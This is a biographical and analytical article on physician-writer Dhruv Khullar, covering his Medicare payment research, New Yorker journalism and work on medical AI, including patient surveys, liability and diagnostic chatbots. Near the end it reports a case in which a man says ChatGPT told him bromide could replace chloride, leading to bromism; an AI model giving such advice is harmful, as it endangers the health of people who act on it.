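# Dhruv Khullar: physician, health-policy researcher and writer on medical AI

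## Medical training, policy research and journalism

Dhruv Khullar is an American physician, health-policy researcher and journalist. He treats patients at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital, is a professor at Weill Cornell Medical College, and writes about medicine and politics for The New Yorker. Much of his research examines how Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, pays doctors, and what doctors and their employers do to earn that money. His New Yorker articles include two on artificial intelligence, "Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?" (2023) and "If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?" (2025).

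### Training and early work in government and television

Khullar received a biology degree from Yale in 2009 and covered sports for the student newspaper, according to the Wikipedia article *Dhruv Khullar*. In 2014 he received an M.D. from the Yale School of Medicine and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, according to his Weill Cornell Medicine staff profile, *Dhruv Khullar, M.D.* He then trained as a resident in internal medicine at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston.

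He also worked at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which draws up the president's budget, during his residency or earlier. True Health Initiative's *Dhruv Khullar*, an undated biography from his residency, describes the job as a recent internship on implementing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans. It also mentions a fellowship at the organisation Social Finance, where he looked at whether social impact bonds could pay for diabetes prevention. (Such bonds raise money from private investors, whom a government repays if the programme works.) A 2018 biography, *Dhruv Khullar, MD, MPP*, lists the budget office first and then a recent spell in the medical unit of ABC News, where he helped to select and explain health stories.

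### Hospital and university posts

Khullar is a hospitalist, a physician who treats only patients admitted to hospital. He usually hands them back to another doctor when they leave. He is an associate attending physician at NewYork-Presbyterian, according to the hospital's *Dhruv Khullar, M.D.*

Khullar joined Weill Cornell in 2017 as an assistant professor. The hospital and the medical school now list him as associate professor of medicine and associate professor of population health sciences. His own website instead lists him as associate professor of health policy and economics, which is the name of his division. He researches health policy, which covers how payment, organisation and law affect medical care.

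One of his two other titles is director of the Physicians Foundation Center for the Study of Physician Practice and Leadership at Weill Cornell. The Physicians Foundation, a nonprofit, set up the centre with a grant because it believed that doctors were losing time with patients and control over their own work, Berlin reported in *New Research Center to Study Physicians' Burdens*. Shortly after the launch, Shryock wrote in the trade magazine Medical Economics that the centre's questions included whether large health systems provide better care than small independent practices and whether corporate ownership improves results for patients. The director then was Lawrence Casalino, a physician and health-services researcher who has co-written many of Khullar's papers. An older author's note in Scientific American lists Khullar as the centre's director of policy dissemination, a title that still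 appears in online biographies.

Khullar is also associate director of the Cornell Health Policy Center, which the medical college and Cornell's school of public policy launched in November 2024. In *Introducing the Cornell Health Policy Center*, its founding directors, McGinty and Barry (2025), wrote that its job is to work with federal, state and local policymakers as well as train researchers.

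### Research on how Medicare pays doctors

Khullar lists his research subjects as value-based care, consolidation and medical innovation. His papers on AI fall under medical innovation. He has written many studies of value-based care and consolidation with Casalino, the economist Amelia Bond and others at Weill Cornell.

Value-based care means paying doctors and hospitals for quality and cost control instead of for each service. Few people object to the principle, but measuring quality costs money. *Time and Financial Costs for Physician Practices to Participate in the Medicare* (Khullar, Bond and colleagues, 2021) examined how much it costs practices to take part in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, or MIPS. MIPS leaves most of Medicare's fee-for-service payment in place but slightly raises or lowers each clinician's fees according to a score for quality, cost, improvement projects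 and the use of electronic records.

The researchers invited 185 practices and interviewed the leaders of 30 by telephone between December 2019 and June 2020. They asked how many hours each kind of employee had spent on MIPS in 2019, and what the practice had paid for software and consultants. They converted the hours to dollars using national pay data. When a practice could not separate the costs of MIPS from those of other quality programmes, the researchers counted toward MIPS only a share of the combined cost, equal to traditional Medicare's share of the practice's patients or revenue.

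Practices spent an average of $12,811 and about 202 hours per physician for the year. Nurses and medical assistants worked 99 of those hours, mostly reading records and entering data into them. Physicians worked almost 54, which the researchers estimated was enough time to see another 212 patients. A perfect score in 2018 raised Medicare fees by only 1.68% in 2020. An average general surgeon brings in about $544,000 a year, and in a typical practice from the sample, roughly 22% of that would come from traditional Medicare, so the increase would be worth about $2,000.

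Those figures make the programme look absurd partly because they leave out the penalty that a practice avoids by scoring well. Penalties were due to reach about 9% by 2022, which would be more than $10,000 for the same surgeon, so a practice might sensibly pay the cost of taking part and still resent it. A few expensive practices also raised the average considerably; the median was $6,859. Practices that disliked MIPS may also have been more willing to be interviewed. The researchers checked this by grouping the interviews by attitude to MIPS and found no significant difference in costs, though a test with 30 practices could easily miss one. Small primary care practices reported $18,466 per physician, compared with $4,107 in large multispecialty groups, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

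Khullar's work on a second programme is more favourable to value-based care. An accountable care organisation is a group of doctors, sometimes with a hospital, that takes financial responsibility for the quality and cost of care for a set of patients. Under the Medicare Shared Savings Program, which began in 2012, Medicare compares its spending on those patients with a benchmark and gives the group part of any saving if it meets quality targets. Earlier research had concluded that these payments exceeded the savings, leaving Medicare between $584 million and $1.42 billion worse off from 2013 to 2021.

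Khullar, Schpero and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Budgetary Impact of the Medicare Shared Savings Program on Traditional Medicare*. They started from a 2025 study by several members of the same team, which had followed the organisations for longer and found that savings grew with experience, from 1.2–1.9% of spending in an organisation's third year to 3.5–4.8% in its sixth. They applied these percentages to each organisation's actual spending, year by year, and estimated gross savings of $20.1 billion to $29.2 billion between 2012 and 2023. After subtracting the $15.8 billion Medicare had paid in bonuses, they estimated its net gain at $4.3 billion to $13.4 billion.

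The figure's reliability depends on its last four years, because the underlying study stopped in 2019 and the team projected its percentages forward to 2023. Multiplying the published savings per patient by the number of patients shows that the years from 2020 account for about $6.5 billion of the higher total and $1.3 billion of the lower one. Without those years, the programme still saves money, but much less. The figure also omits the government's cost of running the programme.

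Such schemes aim to make care fairer as well as to save money. Bond, Schpero and colleagues (2026), with Khullar as last author, compared poorer and better-off patients at 585 accountable care organisations with similar patients elsewhere in *Medicare Shared Savings Program and Disparities for Patients With Low Income*. They looked at avoidable emergency visits, avoidable admissions and unplanned readmissions. Three years after an organisation formed, the gap between its poorer and better-off patients had changed no more than the gap among patients elsewhere. The gap narrowed on at least one measure without harm to better-off patients at 76 organisations, and widened at 68.

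*Changes in Primary Care Practice Setting and Practice Type for Medicare Beneficiaries* (Bond, Schpero and colleagues, 2025), again with Khullar as last author, provides the most useful figures on consolidation, the merging of practices and hospitals into larger businesses. It used a 20% sample of Medicare claims to compare the settings of some 22 million primary care visits in 2012 and 17 million in 2022. The share of visits in physicians' offices fell from 79.2% to 68.8%. Little of that share moved to hospital outpatient departments, which gained only about one percentage point, while rural clinics and federally funded health centres gained three points each. Changes in the type of practice are better evidence of consolidation. Solo primary care doctors' share of visits fell from 33.4% to 24.7%, while practices in which specialists outnumbered primary care doctors took a growing share.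 The study did not measure quality or cost, so it does not show whether the change left patients worse off.

### From The New York Times to The New Yorker

Khullar began writing journalism as a sideline. The earliest pieces cited in his Wikipedia article are an Atlantic essay from August 2014 and a New York Times article from April 2016, "Letting Patients Tell Their Stories". The Wikipedia article says he wrote for both publications while still a student, but a medical student in the class of 2014 would have graduated by then. He was not on the Times staff in these years. In *The Gilded Age of Medicine with Dhruv Khullar, MD* (2025), an episode of The Nocturnists, he told the podcast's host, the physician Emily Silverman, that he freelanced through residency and for a couple of years afterwards. He would notice something on the wards or in new research, write an opinion piece about it, and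 send it to newspapers.

The archive Khullar keeps of his Times articles includes pieces on stigma and suicide among gay people, whether caring for poor patients is getting harder, how longer lives have changed the Supreme Court, and, in January 2019, the risk that AI could worsen health disparities. Several open with a patient and then turn to the studies. The latest Times piece in the archive, "Treating Regret", is dated January 22, 2020.

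Khullar began writing for The New Yorker during the first wave of the coronavirus in New York, when he was treating patients as a hospitalist and somebody put him in touch with an editor at the magazine. After work each day he wrote for a couple of hours, almost as if keeping a diary. Those notes became a series of dispatches, including "Adrenaline, Duty, and Fear", about a New York hospital's response to the virus, which appeared on April 3, 2020. For the next year or two he wrote about little except the pandemic. He then widened his subjects to diet, climate and drugs, and articles he posted in 2026 covered peptide injections, preparedness for a public-health emergency and the science of longevity. Leigh Bureau's *Dhruv Khullar, M.D.*, a speakers' agency biography, lists him as a contributing writer at the magazine.

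He told Silverman that he never wants an article to read like a textbook or a journal paper, even when it draws on journal papers, and that he looks for characters and experts who can help him explain a complicated subject as a story. He told The Minor Consult, a podcast on leadership, that he wrote a December 2025 New Yorker article on the standing of doctors to work something out for himself. He had sensed for years that the profession was changing but couldn't say how. He concluded that it had lost cultural authority, by which he meant a mixture of legitimacy and dependency: the belief that patients have to turn to a doctor, or ought to.

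Khullar's work appeared in *The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2025*. The National Academy of Medicine named him an Emerging Leader in Health and Medicine, and in 2019 he received the Distinguished Fellow Award for Ethical Leadership from FASPE, which runs fellowships at Auschwitz for the study of professional ethics.

### The "Gilded Age" of medicine

Khullar's broadest argument about American health care appeared in The New Yorker as "The Gilded Age of Medicine Is Here", and he set it out at length for The Nocturnists in January 2025. The term "Gilded Age" comes from an 1873 novel that Mark Twain co-wrote, a satire on a period of great fortunes and great poverty. Gilding is a thin layer of gold over a cheaper material, and for Khullar the gold is medicine's real advances: hepatitis C now has a cure, drugs such as Ozempic are changing the treatment of obesity, and some patients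 who would once have needed open-heart surgery go home within a day. But he argues that the money in health care, which takes more than 17% of the American economy, or about $4.5 trillion a year, has drawn in businesses that put revenue ahead of patients.

Khullar's first case is private equity. Private equity firms invest private capital instead of money raised on the stock market, and over the past two decades they have bought hospitals, nursing homes and doctors' practices. Khullar cited research in which Medicare patients had more falls and bloodstream infections after private equity took over a hospital, and nursing home residents became 11% more likely to die after a purchase. He also described Steward Health Care, a hospital chain that began in Massachusetts under a private equity owner and grew to several dozen hospitals. Steward often sold the land under its hospitals to a property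 trust, and the hospitals then paid rent on it. Some ran short of staff, surgical equipment and clean linen. The chain went bankrupt in 2024.

With doctors' practices, a private equity firm instead buys a large practice in one specialty and adds smaller ones nearby, until in some places it employs more than half of the specialists. Khullar granted that this can save money, since ten practices can share one billing office. But it also leaves insurers with nobody else to bargain with, so prices rise. He called Steward an egregious example and said more than once that private equity firms differ. That caution is fair, because Steward's bankruptcy shows how badly such ownership can go but is little evidence of how often it goes badly.

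His second case, Medicare Advantage, affects far more people. Private insurers run these plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare, and more than half of those eligible now choose them, often for extras such as dental and eye care. The government pays insurers more for sicker members. Without this rule, insurers would avoid the people who most need coverage, but it also means they earn more for each added diagnosis. One doctor Khullar interviewed noticed that patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, were getting a second diagnosis, a tendency for their blood to clot. This was arguably accurate, but such a diagnosis can raise the payment without changing anyone's treatment.

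Khullar cited an estimate that the government would spend $80 billion more on people in Medicare Advantage in 2024 than if they had been in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only part of that difference. He also reported insurers' response that they record everything and that traditional Medicare records too little. For *Accountable Care Organization Leader Perspectives on the Medicare Shared Savings Program*, Khullar, Schpero and colleagues (2024) interviewed leaders of 49 accountable care organisations, which work inside traditional Medicare. Many described a push to record patients' illnesses more fully, and one called it an arms race. Any payment that depends on how sick patients look on paper creates an incentive to record more illness, whoever runs the plan.

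Khullar credits Erin Fuse Brown, a professor at the Brown University School of Public Health, with calling data "the oil" of health care. Whoever controls the data can decide how ill patients appear and how good their care appears, and payment depends on both. On this account, the nurses and assistants who spent 99 hours a year per physician on MIPS were preparing that data. Patients once judged a doctor by watching the doctor work, but they now deal with large systems that they can judge only by reported figures, which a system can learn to report well without providing good care.

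Concentrated data also attracts hackers. Change Healthcare, which passes claims between insurers and doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, was involved in almost every part of American medicine by the time UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, owned it. In 2024 hackers shut it down. Practices could not meet their payrolls, patients could not get insurers to cover their medicines, and UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million. Khullar thought the hackers probably just wanted money, but he was more interested in how mergers had given the whole system a single point of failure.

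He criticizes nonprofit hospitals as well as insurers, citing newspaper reports that one chain, Providence, had sent debt collectors after poor patients who were entitled to free care. But he told Silverman that most people in the industry mean well and respond to incentives that nobody much likes. He gave the example of an insurer that pays to keep someone healthy, when the benefit may go to a competitor because people change insurers every few years.

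He is much less definite about remedies. He said that Medicare for everyone, Medicare Advantage for everyone or a repaired version of the present system could each work in theory, and that he is not strongly attached to any of them. That is an honest position for a researcher, but it leaves his forceful criticism without a plan for reform. He does ask doctors to learn how the system works and take part in the arguments over it, since otherwise other people will settle them. He would like to serve in state or federal government someday, and to write a book once he finds an idea worth two or three years of his life.

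## Research and commentary on medical AI before chatbots

Khullar had begun academic work on AI by 2018, about four years before ChatGPT. He wrote two commentaries on it with Fei Wang, a colleague at Weill Cornell, and led two opinion surveys, one on how people felt about AI in their own care and one on who should be held responsible for its mistakes. Medical AI at the time mostly analyzed scans and records and did not hold conversations.

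### Deep learning and its obstacles

Wang, Casalino and Khullar's commentary *Deep Learning in Medicine* discussed a method that was attracting a surge of interest in health care. JAMA Internal Medicine published it online in 2018 and in its March 2019 issue.

The paper begins with a short history. Early medical AI relied on logic rules that experts wrote for particular situations. A programmer might, for instance, have made a computer suggest pneumonia whenever a patient had a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray. More advanced systems, Wang and colleagues explained, learn such rules themselves. From the pixels of an image or the raw entries in a health record, they find which features matter and how much each should count.

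Deep learning was the latest step in that progression. It uses layered networks with many adjustable numbers to learn patterns from data. To teach a network to read chest X-rays, engineers feed it thousands of films with known diagnoses. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's results, and the last one produces a probability of, for example, pneumonia. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the known diagnoses and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, then repeats this many times. The trained network may read new films well without anyone having specified what pneumonia looks like.

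HealthExec's trade-press summary, *5 challenges deep learning faces in medicine*, lists the obstacles the three saw. A reliable model of a complex disease might need millions of samples from several kinds of source, which nobody had. The data hospitals did have were often "scattered and noisy". Bias in a model, or trouble exchanging data between systems, could stop the model from working well beyond the place where it was built. Somebody could contaminate a model, deliberately or by accident. A model might also give a conclusion without a clear explanation of how it got there.

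They proposed addressing these problems with larger and more varied collections of health data, better tools for gathering them, and regulation to keep models secure. They also wanted hospitals to fit deep learning into clinicians' ordinary work so that clinicians could review a model's reasoning. This last proposal is the hardest to accept as it stands, because a doctor can only review reasoning that a person can read, and the lack of such reasoning was already on their list of problems.

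On January 31, between the commentary's online and print dates, The New York Times published *A.I. Could Worsen Health Disparities* (Khullar, 2019), an article for general readers about bias in medical AI. Its title was more political than a medical journal would have used.

### Whether doctors should accept a black box

Wang and Khullar returned to the problem of unexplained AI answers in a commentary with Rainu Kaushal for Annals of Internal Medicine, *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept “black box” medicine?* (2020). A black box is an AI system whose route from input to answer people cannot readily follow. The commentary attributes this difficulty to the size of the models, which rely on vast amounts of data and have millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can print out every parameter, but no single one represents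 a cough or a shadow on a film, so the printout would not tell a doctor why the program suspects pneumonia. Wang, Kaushal and Khullar ask whether physicians and others with a stake in health care should demand more insight into how the algorithms work.

When Wang and colleagues published their paper online on December 16, 2019, some hospitals were already using such systems routinely. At Massachusetts General Hospital, where Khullar had trained, a deep learning model processed all 50,000 screening mammograms done each year and passed its results to the radiologist, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*.

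People who are willing to accept black-box programs often compare them to drugs. Doctors have prescribed some medicines for decades without knowing how they work, because randomized trials showed that they worked. On this view, a program that passes an equally demanding test deserves the same trust. Insisting on an explanation might even lead to more deaths if the explainable program is less accurate.

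The more recent *Stop comparing spells* argues against black-box algorithms. It concedes that it would often be wrong to refuse a program that predicts sepsis merely because its workings are obscure. But it warns that an algorithm trained on one population may fail badly on another, and that nobody notices until patients are harmed. It also disputes the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, arguing that many problems have interpretable solutions, but that these take longer to develop and researchers short of time and money choose what trains faster.

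The comparison with drugs seems too favorable to the software. A tablet is the same in every hospital, but a program's inputs vary with the scanner, the patients and the people who fill in the records, so a good trial in one hospital is weaker evidence about the next. That is mainly a reason to test the program again in each new place. A hospital could catch a silent failure by checking the program's answers against later diagnoses, without knowing how the program reached them. An explanation is probably more useful at the bedside, when a doctor has to decide about one patient and the program's answer looks wrong.

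### What Americans thought in 2019

While that commentary was in press, Khullar's team surveyed the public on a similar question. *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Khullar, Casalino and colleagues, 2022) reported on the survey, which a research firm ran from December 3 to December 18, 2019. The firm used a nationally representative online panel and weighted the sample to correct for groups who were less likely to be reached or to reply. The adjusted response rate was 54%, and 926 adults completed the survey. Although the title refers to patients, the panel represented the adult public as a whole.

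Asked about the next five years, 55.4% of respondents expected AI to make American health care somewhat or much better, and about 6% expected it to make care worse. 19.3% expected minimal change, and 19.0% did not know.

Their comfort varied widely by task, and evidently depended on both how serious the illness was and whether AI was making the diagnosis or delivering it. Asked about AI doing things a doctor usually does, 55.0% were comfortable with it reading their chest X-ray and 52.5% with it recommending an antibiotic. For diagnosing pneumonia the share was 48.0%, and for diagnosing cancer 31.2%. Only 37.1% were comfortable with AI telling them they had pneumonia, and 18.3% with it telling them they had cancer.

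Two questions dealt with black boxes directly. One described a program that was right in 90% of cases but could not explain its answers, and 71.5% of respondents were uncomfortable with receiving a diagnosis from it. The other raised the accuracy to 98%. This cut errors by four fifths, from 10 per 100 patients to 2, but discomfort fell by less than a fifth, to 58.0%.

The survey cannot quite establish that people care more about explanations than about accuracy, because it had no matching question about a program that was right 90% of the time and could explain itself, or about a doctor with the same record. Some respondents may have disliked the idea of a diagnosis from a computer. Others may not have felt much difference between 90% and 98%, although a program that is right 90% of the time makes five times as many mistakes.

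Respondents were clearer about wanting to be told when AI was used. If it had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, 66.0% thought it very important to know and another 29.8% somewhat important. Even for a small role, 45.6% thought it very important, with a higher share among people aged 50 and over (53.6%) than among younger adults (39.6%). People with no opinion on whether AI would improve care were also more likely to think it very important to know about a small role than people with an opinion (59.7% versus 42.3%).

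Of the respondents, 91.5% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make a wrong diagnosis, and 40.0% were very concerned. About seven in ten worried about privacy, and similar shares worried about less time with their doctor and higher costs. Respondents from racial and ethnic minorities were more often very concerned about costs (45.4% against 30.3% of white respondents) and misdiagnosis (46.9% against 35.9%). The gap on time with the doctor was about five points, which could be chance in samples of this size. In both groups, 56% expected AI to improve care. The minority group was mixed and included people who had declined to state their race, so the results show little about any particular community.

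Khullar and colleagues acknowledged that panel members, having agreed to take part in surveys, may differ from other people, and that respondents were younger than nonrespondents. A more basic limit is that respondents were mostly guessing about something unfamiliar. Someone uneasy about a hypothetical program may accept a real one that a trusted doctor recommends, or refuse it after a bad experience.

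### How later surveys compare

Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger sample, made up of actual patients, for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. They collected questionnaires from 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. It was a convenience sample of whoever was there and willing, and about half came from radiology departments.

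Of these patients, 70.2% chose a highly accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow over a more accurate one whose reasoning they could not. Busch and colleagues thought this preference considerably stronger than in Khullar's survey, where they said only 42% of respondents were uncomfortable with accurate but unexplained diagnoses. They had reversed the figures. At 98% accuracy, 42.0% of Khullar's respondents were comfortable and 58.0% were not, so the two results are closer than Busch and colleagues thought. Their own question also did not specify how much more accurate the unexplained AI was, so the result does not establish how many extra mistakes people would accept in exchange for an explanation.

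The two surveys differ on cancer. In the hospital survey, 54.6% viewed AI diagnosing cancer positively, compared with the 31.2% who were comfortable with it in 2019. People may have grown used to the idea, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. The hospital questionnaire described "certified" software and allowed a neutral answer, which 28.1% chose. Khullar's had no neutral answer and described AI taking over part of the doctor's job. Most of the hospital patients did not want that either. If AI and doctors were about equally accurate, 72.9% wanted them to diagnose together, with the doctor making the final decision, while 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone and 6.6% wanted the doctor to diagnose without AI.

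In a German survey, the same patients' support for medical AI varied with the question. Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 198 people with MRI appointments at a hospital in Aachen in 2022 and 2023. Asked how they felt about AI in medicine, 60.9% were in favour and 36.0% did not know. Given a list of uses to tick, 87.2% approved of AI in diagnostics but 28.2% approved of it in triage, which decides who is seen and in what order. As in Khullar's survey, most people wanted to be told about AI, with 84.0% wishing to know about it in at least one of these uses.

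Researchers also disagree about whether sick people are warier. Busch and colleagues found that 56% of hospital patients in very poor health had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. If that is right, surveys of the general public will overstate support for AI among the people most likely to encounter it. But Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025), in *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, found that among 6,904 Canadians surveyed in late 2023, comfort with AI rose slightly with each chronic condition a person had. People over 65 were also more comfortable than the youngest group. The results may differ because the hospital patients rated their own health while the Canadians reported diagnoses, and a person with several diagnoses can feel fairly well.

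The Canadian paper's abstract gives 44.6% as the share comfortable with AI in health care, but that figure covers only people who answered "moderately comfortable". Since 42.4% expressed some discomfort, about 13% must have been very comfortable, which brings the total who were comfortable to nearly 58%.

All three of these studies used answers from 2023 or earlier, when many people had barely tried a chatbot. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* is a better test of change because it compares about 3,100 American adults in May 2023 with a similar number in November 2025. The share who had heard or read "a lot" about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, rose from 26.5% to 42.9%, while the belief that AI is better at diagnosis rose by only four points. Khullar's team had suggested that patients might benefit from education about AI, but simply hearing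 more about it did not make Americans as a whole measurably more comfortable with primary care led by AI.

In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 81.1% of 524 respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI, so they may be as worried about doctors as about machines. The question was leading, though, because it described doctors who accept the results "without critically questioning" them.

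### Who should answer for AI's mistakes

Khullar and nearly the same group of co-authors had published their other survey in 2021, in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association. It compared the views of physicians and the public on who should be liable when care that involves AI goes wrong. Both groups named physicians most often, but the public did so more (66.0%) than physicians did (57.3%). Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the software vendor liable (43.8% to 32.9%) and the health care organisation liable (29.2% to 22.6%). The percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could evidently name more than one party.

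Self-interest could explain the differences, but most physicians still accepted responsibility, which is more striking. Physicians' views did not vary by specialty. Younger members of the public were more likely than older ones to hold almost everyone liable.

Opinions like these do not settle what the law is or should be, but they have some practical importance in the United States, where lay jurors may decide malpractice cases. The law article *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that the prospect of liability is also likely to affect whether doctors follow AI advice, hospitals adopt the tools and companies build them.

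A general question about who is liable leaves out what the doctor did with the AI's advice, which experiments suggest matters a great deal. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* tested the judgments of 2,000 American adults. Giving standard care and accepting the AI's recommendation each reduced the liability they assigned to a physician. A later study of more than 1,300 people, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), suggested that people blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Both results are about lay opinion. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that court-appointed experts determine liability in some countries, and these experts may judge differently from laypeople.

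For American doctors, this makes the black-box problem worse. A doctor who disagrees with a program and cannot see its reasons has a legal motive to go along with it, even though patients want the doctor there to make the final decision. AJMC (2026) reported that legal responsibility in radiology still rests largely with physicians and that software companies seldom face much liability. The public preferred roughly this arrangement in Khullar's survey.

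## Views on AI diagnosis and therapy chatbots

Khullar's two New Yorker articles on AI are about large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. "Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?" (2023) is about AI in psychotherapy. "If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?" appeared in September 2025. Khullar discussed the second article and his own use of AI on Tradeoffs, a health-policy podcast, in October 2025. He also discussed the article with Krys Boyd of the Dallas radio station KERA in *Would you go to an A.I. doctor?* (2025), an episode that KERA's Think ran again in February 2026. He returned to the subject that month on The Minor Consult.

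### The CaBot demonstration

Before he began reporting, Khullar assumed that AI could do little more than list five to seven possible causes of a symptom such as breathlessness and roughly rank them by likelihood. At Harvard in the summer of 2025, he watched a system called CaBot compete with Daniel Restrepo, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital. Both worked from the same description of a 41-year-old patient and had to explain their reasoning. CaBot reached the right diagnosis, cited the medical literature and made small jokes like a doctor addressing colleagues. Khullar had long wondered how AI could do the thinking that doctors do, but after the contest he found it hard to see why it couldn't.

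*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes how CaBot was built. The system is named after Richard Cabot, who made case conferences part of medical teaching at Massachusetts General. At these conferences, an expert who does not know the answer reasons aloud through a difficult case. The New England Journal of Medicine has published them since 1923. CaBot's core was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Given a new case, the system finds the two most similar old ones and imitates the style of the experts who discussed them. It then searches a library of about 1.6 million abstracts, up to 25 times, and lists possible diagnoses with the arguments for and against each.

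CaBot struck Khullar as lifelike partly because its developers had instructed it to say "uh" and "um". Five internal medicine doctors read pairs of written discussions, one by CaBot and one by the human expert, and correctly identified CaBot's in only 16 of 62 trials. Guessing would have given about 31 correct answers, so the doctors probably noticed differences but mistook CaBot's style for the human's. Restrepo is also a co-author of the CaBot paper, so the contest was a demonstration by the developers, not an independent test. Caruso reported in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that Harvard was developing CaBot for teaching and that it was not ready for the clinic.

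### How well such systems diagnose

Khullar first claims that the technology is "really, really good", especially models prepared for the task. Accuracy figures support this for written cases. On 377 published case conferences, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% and in its top ten in 84%. In an earlier study of 302 such cases, 20 internists who could search the internet ranked it first in 24% and in their top ten in 45%. The internists worked alone on rare diseases from every specialty, whereas in a hospital they would have called a specialist, but the gap is still very wide.

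These scores are mostly due to the general model, o3, which achieved them without CaBot's search tools. OpenAI also sold o3 to ChatGPT subscribers. The difference between impressive specialised systems and unreliable public chatbots is therefore smaller than Khullar makes it sound in the interview, and the quality of a chatbot's answers depends heavily on which model a person uses and what they tell it.

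The model's accuracy depends heavily on what it is told. Buckley and colleagues also gave it each case in stages. After the first stage, typically the patient's early symptoms, the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in o3's list only 27% of the time. By the fifth stage, accuracy had risen by 29 percentage points. Khullar said on The Minor Consult that these scores come partly from how the cases were curated, whereas real patients' symptoms may not match the textbook. One kind of curation mattered little, though, since removing the normal findings, which a doctor would have had to think of checking, lowered first-choice accuracy by only four or five percentage points.

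A study in Science came closer to ordinary practice. Hoodline (2026) reported that the study's experiments included 76 randomly chosen emergency charts from a Boston hospital, with graders who did not know whether a doctor or OpenAI's older o1-preview had written each answer. The model matched or beat the average physician on most of the study's tasks. Real charts are messier than teaching cases, but they still contain only what a clinician thought to ask and write down.

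Khullar's example of a hard diagnosis was a patient with shortness of breath. His team suspected heart failure and gave diuretics, which remove fluid, but these did not help. An X-ray then seemed to show pneumonia hidden behind the heart, so they started antibiotics, but the patient got worse. After five days they identified interstitial lung disease, which made it hard for oxygen to pass into the blood. Khullar explained that no single test could have revealed the disease at the start, and that the failed treatments served as tests.

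He thought it very possible that CaBot would have noticed a subtle sign on the CT scan and reached the diagnosis sooner. But imaging is where CaBot is least likely to help. When Buckley and colleagues tested o3 on multiple-choice diagnosis from images, it was right for 76% of skin images but only 55% of radiology images. Given only the images and tables from 356 conferences, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 19% of them. If CaBot had helped this patient, it would more likely have done so by reading in the notes that treatments for supposed heart failure and then supposed pneumonia had both failed.

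### De-skilling and the danger to patients

Khullar also says that relying too much on AI could make doctors worse at their work and injure patients. De-skilling means losing a professional skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. He described a medical student, Benjamin Popokh, who for a while typed each patient's symptoms and test results into an AI as soon as he left the room. Popokh began to worry that he was no longer thinking cases through, and felt strange presenting the AI's output as his own thoughts.

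Khullar does not treat every lost skill as a disaster; he acknowledged that doctors were probably better at feeling the liver and listening to the heart before they relied on scans. But he considers reasoning different, partly because doctors need it to check the AI's output. As evidence that skills can fade, he cited gastroenterologists who became worse at spotting polyps after using AI to find them.

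That finding comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021. The study covered only colonoscopies that the centres' 19 experienced endoscopists performed without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The two groups of patients differed somewhat, and Zhou noted that the paper does not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

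*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial, planned in advance, that found no such decline. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations, then 26.7%, then 27.2%. The rate for the seven beginners rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first. The trial's margins of error rule out a fall as steep as the Polish one, but not a smaller one. The experienced endoscopists also did no better with AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

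Together, the two studies make rapid de-skilling in colonoscopy doubtful. They offer little evidence about Popokh's problem, because searching a video for polyps differs from working out why someone is ill, and neither study involved a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those who had ChatGPT-4o named the right disease in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those with ordinary resources only. But the trial did not measure how the students performed later without the model, which is what a medical school would need to know.

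As an example of the danger to patients, Khullar told Tradeoffs about a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT for a salt substitute, took bromide, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Khullar said this would never happen with a real doctor. The published report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is less definite about what ChatGPT did. The man, who had studied nutrition in college, decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and he used sodium bromide bought online instead of table salt for three months. His blood bromide level reached 1,700 mg per litre, far above the normal upper limit of 7.3.

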